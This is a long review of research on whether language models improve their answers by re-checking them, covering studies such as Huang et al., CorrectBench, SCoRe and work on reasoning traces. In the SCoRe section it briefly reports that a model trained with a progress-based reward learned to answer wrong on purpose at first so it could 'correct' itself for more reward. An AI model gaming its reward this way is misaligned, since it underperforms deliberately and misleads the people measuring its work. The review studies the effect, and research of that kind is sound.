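The belief would need much less explaining if it were true, which is what van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara's 2011 study appeared to show before its retraction. They had analysed the answers of 2,555 third-graders to a 65-question mathematics assessment. Kim (2019), in *Apples to Oranges*, reproduces their counts:

| First answer | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
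|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 56,587 | 11,543 |
| Right | 1,454 | 96,481 |

Wrong-to-right changes outnumbered right-to-wrong ones by almost eight to one. Pupils changed 1.5% of their initially right answers to wrong ones (the harm rate) and 17% of their initially wrong answers to right ones (the recovery rate). The average score rose from 59% to 65%, or about four marks per pupil, a far larger gain than the medical students made.

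Van der Linden and colleagues used item response theory to take ability into account. In its simplest version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Using a more elaborate model, they found a loss from changing answers. They concluded that computer-adaptive tests might not need to let people review earlier questions, because "little may be gained and much risked".

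That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table. The pupils gained 11,543 marks by changing answers and lost 1,454, for a net gain of about 10,000. Accounting for ability might help explain who gained those marks, but the total would still be a gain.

The researchers explained in an erratum that the error behind the retraction was misaligned data files, in which entries that belong together weren't matched up. For example, an analysis of such files might compare one pupil's first answer with another pupil's final answer and find a change that nobody made. Kim checked with the researchers and confirmed that the error had not affected the table.

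Van der Linden and colleagues then tried to fit their model to the corrected data, but it failed to converge, meaning that the estimates didn't settle as the computer repeatedly adjusted them. The researchers therefore had no reliable estimate to replace the one they had withdrawn. This leaves their claim of a loss without support, though it isn't evidence that changing answers helps.

Brent Bridgeman, who later worked on the GRE study, published the reanalysis in 2012 as *A simple answer to a simple question on changing answers*. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 76% figure from it, which shows that most examinees gained but doesn't separate strong examinees from weak ones.

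On the licensing exam, however, the high-, medium- and low-ability groups all gained marks on average by changing answers. Kim's own reanalysis of the third-graders' data gives more support to the traditional advice. It indicates that pupils gained from the changes they chose to make but would have lost marks by changing the answers they kept.

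## The case against models re-checking themselves unaided

In the standard experiment, a model has to reconsider every answer, including the kind that Kim's third-graders were right not to change. Many researchers expect this to help little. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct a mistake didn't give the right answer in the first place. If a model could recognize that an answer was wrong, that ability should already have led it to a different one.

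Critics of unaided re-checking argue that when a model is well trained and the first prompt is clear, its first answer is already about the best it can give. Asking for a review adds words to the prompt but no facts about the question. The model then responds to the question and the request together, and that response may be further from the truth than an answer to the question alone. On this view, a second pass adds noise if the model just answers again from scratch, and bias if the request pushes it in some direction, such as towards changing its answer.

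Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, put the argument in terms of information. Let *x* be the question, *Y* the right answer and *A* the model's first answer. The model produces *A* from *x* and some randomness in word choice, so anyone who already has *x* learns nothing more about *Y* by seeing *A*. In symbols, H(*Y* | *x*, *A*) = H(*Y* | *x*), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A hint from outside the model could lower this uncertainty.

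The equation is correct, but re-checking could still help without adding information. Doing long division on paper adds no information either, since the two numbers already determine the result, yet people get more divisions right on paper than in their heads. Entropy describes what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could conclude. A real model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, and a second pass gives it more. Tao and colleagues treat their claim as a prediction to test, which seems right.

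### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of questions. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA, a trivia set whose questions require several facts. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

Each round of criticism and revision took two more calls to the model. The request for criticism read, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."

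| Accuracy (%) | Calls | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 1 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, after one review | 3 | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 5 | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 1 | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, after one review | 3 | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 5 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

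Review never raised a score above that of the first answers. The worst result was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where its right answers fell from about 925 to 465 after one review. It must therefore have changed at least 460 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of about 50%, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question, so a model prompted to reconsider can easily switch to one.

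On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 changed far fewer answers, but it changed more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. One problem was to find how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first gave the right answer, $75. When it reviewed its work, it labeled that answer a mistake and changed it to $37.50.

Some of these results are weaker than they look in the table. GPT-4's six-point fall on HotpotQA is a difference of six questions. Huang and colleagues also chose the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always judged its first answer correct, so the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA was measured on only one version of an old model. Other review prompts didn't improve the model's arithmetic. The researchers didn't search for one that would, because such a search uses known answers as feedback and could improve the first prompt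 just as well.

### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same benchmarks. RCI prompting had added about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, and Reflexion had done well on HotpotQA. Both methods relied on oracle labels. When Huang and colleagues also used oracle labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA.

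They compared the models with random guessing to find out how much of such a gain reflects skill. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. After each wrong answer is pointed out, a guesser picks at random from the options not yet tried. If a share *x* of answers is right before round *k*, the expected share afterwards is *x* + (1 − *x*)/(5 − *k*), so the guesser gets everything right by the fourth round. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, the guesser reaches 81.9% after one round and 87.9% after two. GPT-3.5 itself reached 89.7%. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, well below the 91.0% expected from guessing.

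Tao and colleagues later ran a similar check on five models. They told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. The questions had four options, so guessing among the other three would fix a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only 17% each, so knowing which answers were wrong was evidently not enough for them.

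A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. In one test of the Self-Refine method, the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use them all, but the review step included a check for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the test on GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% of the concepts to 61.1% over seven calls. When they used a first prompt that asked for all the concepts, one call covered 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

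Kamoi and colleagues found the same two faults across the field in their 2024 survey. They call a comparison unfair if the revision gets instructions or resources that the first answer didn't. In several studies of harmful language, for example, researchers asked for a harmless reply only at the review stage. For some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples were wrong in the first prompt but right in the review prompt. A fair test starts from what Kamoi and colleagues call the "best-possible initial responses".

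"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?", a 2024 survey, found no major study showing that a model could correct itself in general tasks, under fair conditions, using only feedback it was prompted to generate. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as combining four numbers to make 24. For other tasks, the survey questions the popular idea that recognizing a mistake is easier than avoiding it. It identifies feedback as the bottleneck, because models can usually improve an answer when given reliable comments but seldom produce such comments on their own work.

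More recently, however, Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that hints about where an error lay made all three models tested do worse on hard arithmetic problems. This result and Tao and colleagues' experiment suggest that some models have trouble using feedback as well as producing it. Neither kind of hint explained what was wrong, though, so a fuller comment might still have helped.

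### Comparing methods at equal cost

Even if review improves a model's answers, the extra model calls might be better used another way. The usual alternative is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. The model generates each answer independently, with no prompt to correct an earlier one.

Voting can help because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, at least two of three will be right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. Real attempts by the same model share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller than this, and voting hurts accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. But any method that uses three calls should have to beat a vote among three answers.

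Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5, this time the March version, on all of GSM8K.

| Answers generated | Debate (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate beat the 76.7% that GPT-3.5 scored with a single answer, but it used several more calls. Increasing the number of answers from six to nine did not improve debate's score, while it raised voting's by almost three points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly as an inefficient form of voting. Self-review did worse than either, leaving GPT-3.5 slightly below its single-answer score after three calls.

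*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) lists later comparisons that support the same conclusion. In one, having a model write out a check of each candidate answer took up to eight times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. The paper's own experiments tested one model reviewing another. Across 48 pairs of freely downloadable models, choosing between two independent answers was about 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than having one model revise the other's answer, and it cost less in every pair.

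Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether answers match, so it can't choose among five different essays. For such tasks, Kamoi and colleagues suggest generating several responses and using a separate check to pick the best.

### How review overturns right answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied how models change right answers to wrong ones. They gave seven models the 3,270 yes/no questions in BoolQ and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The recovery rates in the last column can be calculated from the other three columns.

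| Model | First accuracy (%) | After review (%) | Harm rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 |
| o1-mini | 78.3 | 74.1 | 15.6 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.4 | 50.1 | 58.2 | 70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 20 |

All seven models lost accuracy, but in different ways. The two Llama-3 models changed most of their answers, right or wrong, and ended up close to the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o was far more selective, changing its wrong answers at more than twice the rate of its right ones. It still lost five points because it started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones overall.

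Harm rates were higher still in AlfWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household chores step by step. GPT-4o completed 47 of 134 tasks on its first attempt, then failed 36 of them on its second. O1-mini completed only 13, then failed 12 of them. Zhang and colleagues compare such failures to human overthinking and perfectionism. In one case, a model that had fetched two pillows one at a time tried to save effort by carrying both at once, which the game doesn't allow. But chance alone could explain o1-mini's result. If a model succeeds at random on a tenth of its attempts, it will fail about nine in ten of the tasks it first completed when it tries them again.

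Over ten rounds of "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the yes/no questions. Krishna (2023), in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, had already noticed this wavering and called it "self-doubt". Krishna's prompt told GPT-3.5 to keep its answer if it found no errors. Asked how Canada came to be part of the UK, the model correctly chose the option that said Canada is independent. It then switched to an option that said Canada is part of the UK, returned to the correct one, and left it again for "historical reasons". Its explanations described Canada as independent throughout, so the model had not lost the relevant fact.

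Zhang and colleagues also looked for the wavering inside the Llama models, whose inner workings are open to inspection. These models process text in a stack of layers, and a tool called the tuned lens estimates which answer a model would give if it stopped at a given layer. The estimated answer switched between layers with an average frequency of 14.1% during review, up from 8.3% during the first answer. In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." affected confidence very similarly from layer to layer. The researchers infer that the supposedly neutral question works much like a denial.

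Next they tested which part of the conversation most influenced the final answer by deleting pieces of the text and measuring how the log-probability of that answer changed. When a model abandoned a right answer, the review request was the most influential part more often than the question or the first answer was. When it kept a right answer, the question tended to matter more. The first answer was never the most influential part in those cases, even though the final answer matched it. If the models had been checking their earlier work, one would expect that work to have more influence.

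Those measurements show an association, but two attempted remedies give better evidence of a cause. Repeating the question after the review request cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 11.3% to 6.0% and nearly eliminated its loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 58.8% to 52.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten conversations in which the model kept a right answer, and Llama-3.1-8B on four such conversations. All three models' harm rates on the yes/no questions fell to zero.

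The examples probably changed the models' habit of abandoning answers when asked to review them, since so few examples can't have taught them much about the subjects of thousands of questions. Review now raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.1 points, so it hadn't simply learned to keep every answer. These results support the sceptics' account of what went wrong, but also suggest that the fault is easier to fix than their general argument implies.

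### Free text and multiple choice

The form of the answer affects how often a model changes it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of questions, each presented with and without answer options. One set asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other tests common misconceptions. The models reviewed their answers up to five times. Five of the models were small or medium-sized, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the sixth was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

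When the models wrote answers in their own words, they made many changes. Early changes often corrected mistakes, but later rounds brought more changes from right to wrong as answers drifted away from the question. On multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their right answers and most of their wrong ones. In both formats, accuracy stayed mostly flat from the first or second round of review through the fifth.

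Rahmani and colleagues attribute the stability of multiple-choice answers to the fixed list of options, which keeps a model from drifting off the question but also makes it hard to switch to an option the model first rated as unlikely. A fixed list doesn't always keep answers stable, since GPT-3.5 changed hundreds of right answers to wrong ones on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple choice. The review prompts may account for the difference. Huang and colleagues told the model to find problems, while Rahmani and colleagues told models only to review their previous responses.

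A program also graded the multiple-choice answers, while language models judged the free-text ones. An inconsistent judge could mark an answer as newly right or wrong when only its wording had changed. Rahmani and colleagues add that larger recent models might behave differently.

### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that their makers have since replaced. Tao and colleagues tested a somewhat later group of five, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and had both the models and crowdworkers answer questions and then review their answers. In one task, they picked which of four explanations best accounted for a given answer to a mathematics problem. Review raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 83% to 88%, but changed the models' accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. For four of the five models, reviewing was statistically no better than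 answering again.

On a second task, guessing the star rating that went with a film review, all five models moved further from the true rating, while the crowdworkers moved closer. Part of the models' decline in accuracy came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether they agreed with it. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the decline shrank but didn't disappear.

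They also tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 and report the same pattern, in which even strong models can't reliably improve their answers by reviewing them. But the first five models' losses on the mathematics task were far smaller than GPT-3.5's steep drop on CommonSenseQA. Zhang and Shrestha likewise report that models kept over 90% of their right answers when reviewing their own solutions, although they tested freely downloadable models rather than the leading commercial systems. Zhang's audit of 29 such models found losses in 9 of 26 tests on causal reasoning, so a loss is far from certain even among these models.

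Better models may have less to gain from review because their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. Li reports that GPT-3.5 got 66% of its first answers right and corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since DeepSeek made only about 30 errors on the 500 problems and corrected about five.

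Few tests cover the leading models of 2026, and their results are mixed. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models classify astronomical events and then try again. Claude Opus 4.7 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4, with its extended reasoning switched off, had a harm rate of 30%. However, the test used only 35 cases per model, and GPT-5.4 still gained one right answer overall.

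In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 116 medium and hard programming problems newer than the models' training data. Each model wrote a program for each problem and then reviewed it without running it. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed three programs and broke three others, so its total stayed at 106 solved problems, as the sceptics would predict. But OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, fixed 21 programs and broke six, raising its total from 83 to 98.

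The Codex result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that unaided review can't work, but it doesn't remove the objection about cost. Codex with self-review cost about 31 cents per problem and solved 84.5%, while a single attempt by Claude cost about 23 cents and solved 91.4%.

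## The case that models can improve by re-checking

Codex improved its programs by rereading them, and some researchers think rereading could help with other tasks too. They argue that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Someone who takes ten minutes to think of a crossword answer needs only a second to see that it doesn't fit the squares. A second pass should therefore help most where the model can test its answer against the question. If checking is easier, a model could also recognize a mistake it had failed to avoid, which Huang and colleagues doubted.

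### Why some answers are easy to check

Logic satisfiability problems are the clearest example. Each one lists conditions and asks for a set of true and false values that meets all of them. Here is a small one with three unknowns, A, B and C:

1. A is true or B is true.
2. A is false or C is true.
3. B is false or C is false.
4. A is true or C is true.

Suppose a model answers that A, B and C are all true. Checking the answer shows that conditions 1, 2 and 4 hold but condition 3 fails, so the answer is wrong and either B or C must be changed to false. Making C false breaks condition 2. Making B false meets all four conditions, so the right answer is that A and C are true and B is false.

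Three unknowns allow eight combinations, and each extra unknown doubles the number, so 20 unknowns allow more than a million. Checking one combination still takes a single pass through the list of conditions. An answer that meets every condition is right, so a model that checks properly has no reason to abandon it. If the argument is sound, review should fix many wrong answers to these problems and spoil very few right ones.

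### Five models on logic, reasoning and word games

Stav and colleagues tested this on 234 satisfiability problems and three word games. They also used about 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. Five models answered, reviewed every answer and gave a final one. The table shows their scores before and after review.

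| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (%) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers (%) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
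| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle (0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman (%) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

The Gemini Pro column combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study and the researchers finished with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant.

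Re-checking produced the largest gains and the least harm on satisfiability problems. Answers went from right to wrong on at most 2.1% of all satisfiability problems, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. The harm rates differ more sharply, with Claude Haiku 4.5 losing none of its right answers on satisfiability but 38% of them on BBEH's multiple-choice questions.

Part of this contrast may come from the prompts. On satisfiability, the first prompt was to find values that meet every condition. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review prompt added no new facts, but it did add an instruction to check the conditions one by one. A fair test by Kamoi and colleagues' standard would include that instruction in the first prompt too, and a single call might then achieve much of the gain. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with voting at equal compute.

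The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence. DeepSeek corrected 30 wrong answers there but changed 17 of its 27 initially right answers to wrong ones. When first answers are right less often than guessing would be, changing them at random raises the score. On questions with five options, for example, guessing would score 20%, the same as DeepSeek's score after review.

### Which tasks gain most

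Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task for how easily one can verify an answer and how much reasoning the task requires. They then compared the scores with the average gain from review across the five models. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Accuracy before review hardly predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.05.

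Film recommendations scored low on both measures, and review lowered accuracy on them by 4.3 points. Accuracy rose 10.1 points on counting objects, which the judges considered easy to verify, but only 3.1 points on matching brackets, the task with the highest verifiability score. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. The judges gave these a verifiability score of only 36 out of 100, perhaps because a short final answer doesn't show the full arrangement to check against the clues. They also gave zebra puzzles the highest reasoning score, so a second attempt at a long deduction may help even without an easy check.

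In the word games, a move can be better or worse without being right or wrong. Codenames asks one player to give a one-word clue that leads a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues and lost about a tenth of its score, which Stav and colleagues describe as over-revision. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and DeepSeek 77%, and both scored higher. Frequent changes therefore can't fully explain Claude's loss, and its new clues must also have been worse on average than those they replaced.

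### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a larger comparison that tests more correction methods, 11 in all, on everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. It also reports how often two of the methods fixed or spoiled answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its "correction rate" is the recovery rate, and its "misjudgment rate" is the harm rate.

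| Method | Rate (%) | GPQA (science) | AQUA (mathematics) | HotpotQA (trivia) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Recovery | 31.6 | 36.0 | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| CoVe | Harm | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| RARR | Recovery | 30.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| RARR | Harm | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them and then revises. This is intrinsic self-correction because the model uses no outside information. At CoVe's overall rates, a model that got 70 of 100 questions right would fix about 12 wrong answers and spoil about five right ones. These results are much better than the 2023 experiments suggest. Specific questions about a draft may work better than a general request to find problems.

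The average results across models call for more caution. CoVe raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the researchers read the answers, and re-checking may have partly fixed that problem. CoVe's average gain on school arithmetic was 5.8 points, and on CommonsenseQA accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

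### Tests, tools and proof checkers

RARR searches for outside evidence before revising, so it isn't intrinsic self-correction. Such evidence can make a large difference. Reflexion, another method in CorrectBench, lowered average accuracy on school arithmetic from 86.5% to 67.6% without tools, but raised it to 89.9% with them. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered accuracy by 16 points without tools and raised it by two with them.

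Outside evidence can also mislead. CRITIC, which also relies on tools, lowered arithmetic scores by nine points. Tie and colleagues attributed 22% of failed corrections on science and mathematics questions to outdated or incorrect facts that the model had looked up. A programming test shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tested. A proof checker can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

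A short program can test a satisfiability answer perfectly and with less computation than a language model, which weakens the practical case for intrinsic self-correction on tasks like this, where it works best. The model's own check is more useful when an answer can be tested against the question but nobody has written a program to do it.

### Training a model to correct itself

The experiments so far mostly used models as their developers released them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained models to review their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to give the kinds of responses that earn rewards. A program set the rewards by comparing answers with known solutions, but the model didn't get this feedback when the researchers tested it afterwards.

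The researchers started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its answers. They first tried training it to imitate good revisions. Training on its own successful corrections increased the loss from 11.2 points to 14.2. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones instead produced a gain of 1.8 points. When they added examples of right answers that stayed right, reviewing no longer fixed or spoiled any answers.

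Imitation had two weaknesses. The model learned to fix the mistakes in its training examples, which differed from the mistakes it made after training. It also tended to show what Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse, giving the best first answer it could and then barely changing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too, because on the training problems the model got the same reward for keeping a right first answer as for correcting a wrong one.

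Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes any drift in the first answers from those of the original model. This teaches the model to treat the two attempts differently. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, apart from a smaller penalty for drift, is

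*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α set to 2 for illustration, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer → second answer | Reward for answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one now earns less reward than getting both answers wrong. But correcting a wrong answer earns more than giving two right ones, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes this happening when the reward was *r*₂ − *r*₁ alone, because worse first answers left more room for improvement. When the reward was *r*₂ alone, the model didn't learn to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues add the bonus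 only to the second answer's reward, which may be why their model's first answers got better.

After SCoRe training, accuracy on MATH was 60.0% before review and 64.4% after it. The model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone, as the share of right answers it made wrong on review fell from 30% to about 2%. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On programming problems, review raised another Gemini model's accuracy by 12.2 points after training, compared with 3.0 before.

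A model trained to give a single good answer is a fairer baseline than the untrained model. It scored 61.8% on the first attempt, so SCoRe's advantage was 2.6 points, and it required a second call. SCoRe also did well against voting with the same compute. Voting over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, whereas generating 16 solutions and revising each once before voting raised it by 10.5. This partly answers the sceptics' objection about compute, at least for a model trained to revise.

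In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch between solving a problem and verifying the solution. If the model finds an error, it tries again; otherwise it stops. They compared two ways of verifying. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, accepted 91% of right answers when it verified by solving the problem again, but caught only 57% of wrong ones. When it verified without solving again, it accepted 83% of right answers and caught 68% of wrong ones. Solving again was more accurate overall, but Ma and colleagues chose the other method because it was less biased towards approving an answer.

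They first trained this model on 3,111 worked examples of trying, checking and correcting, which raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 84.4% when they rewarded only the final solution, and to 83.4% when they rewarded every correct solution and every correct verdict.

Most of that rise probably has little to do with self-correction. The same model reached 80.2% after training on a similar number of long solutions from a stronger model, and its developer's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%. The better evidence for self-correction is that reinforcement learning raised the recovery rate and lowered the harm rate, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' study.

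### What reasoning models do after reaching an answer

A reasoning model's written working, or trace, shows how much the model gains from checking its answer unprompted. Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged. They also found that checks after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models did more checking on easier problems, where they had less to fix.

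Other researchers have also found that most checks confirm what the model had already concluded. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge each check and found that 85% to 95% were confirming. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, after every sentence and made it answer. Its answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the last change.

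A check that confirms a right answer may still be worth making, since it isn't clear in advance which check will find a mistake. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its output was 30% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

Checking may also help during training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces that stopped at either the first or the sixth candidate answer. Training on the longer traces led to accuracy about four points higher, almost entirely because first answers improved. Reinforcement learning on two other models added 4.6 and 7.7 points to first-answer accuracy but at most 0.3 points through later checks. Adding more examples of successful corrections didn't help models correct themselves. SCoRe's results suggest that the reward has to depend on the revision itself.

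Some models correct many of their own answers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. One model switched from a settled answer to another on 32% of questions, and 52% of these switches ended on the right answer. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, so at most 28% could have gone from right to wrong. These proportions are close to the 51% and 25% that Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues found for answer changes in exams.

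Long reasoning can also spoil an answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two models limits of 500 to 16,000 tokens per problem. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-32B correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided to double-check and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and found explicit second-guessing like this in 54.

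They conclude that right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right ones beyond about 7,000 tokens, but their counts are inconsistent with their description. They list 31 right-to-wrong changes from 1,000 tokens onward and 79 from 12,000 onward, although the first figure should include the second. Accuracy on the 60 competition problems fell by only 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. The examples show that second-guessing can ruin an answer, but the counts don't reliably show how often it does.

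Wrong traces do contain more late revision. According to *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), the first substantial backtracking on one set of competition problems typically came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Near the end, heavy revision was about six times as likely in wrong traces. This doesn't show that late revision causes errors, because a model stuck on a hard problem will probably revise more and fail more often.

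*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows how the same difference in difficulty can make longer reasoning look harmful. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running gained 20.0 points, but accuracy dropped by 24.4 points because the traces that finished were mostly right. This could also explain why Zhou, Ling and colleagues found lower accuracy when a model chose to write more, but not why they found losses when they forced a model to continue on every problem.

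To measure harm directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin found 379 points at which a smaller DeepSeek model had the right answer, whether or not it later lost that answer. They restarted the reasoning four times from each point, and the model lost the right answer in 3.6% of the continuations. Most losses came from a few problems. At 90 of the points, they also inserted a false statement that the answer was wrong, along with an incorrect replacement. The model was then right only 32% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time if it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the false statement.

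Stopping every trace at its best moment, which requires knowing the right answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. These experiments covered only mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so continued reasoning may do more harm, or more good, on other tasks or in larger models.

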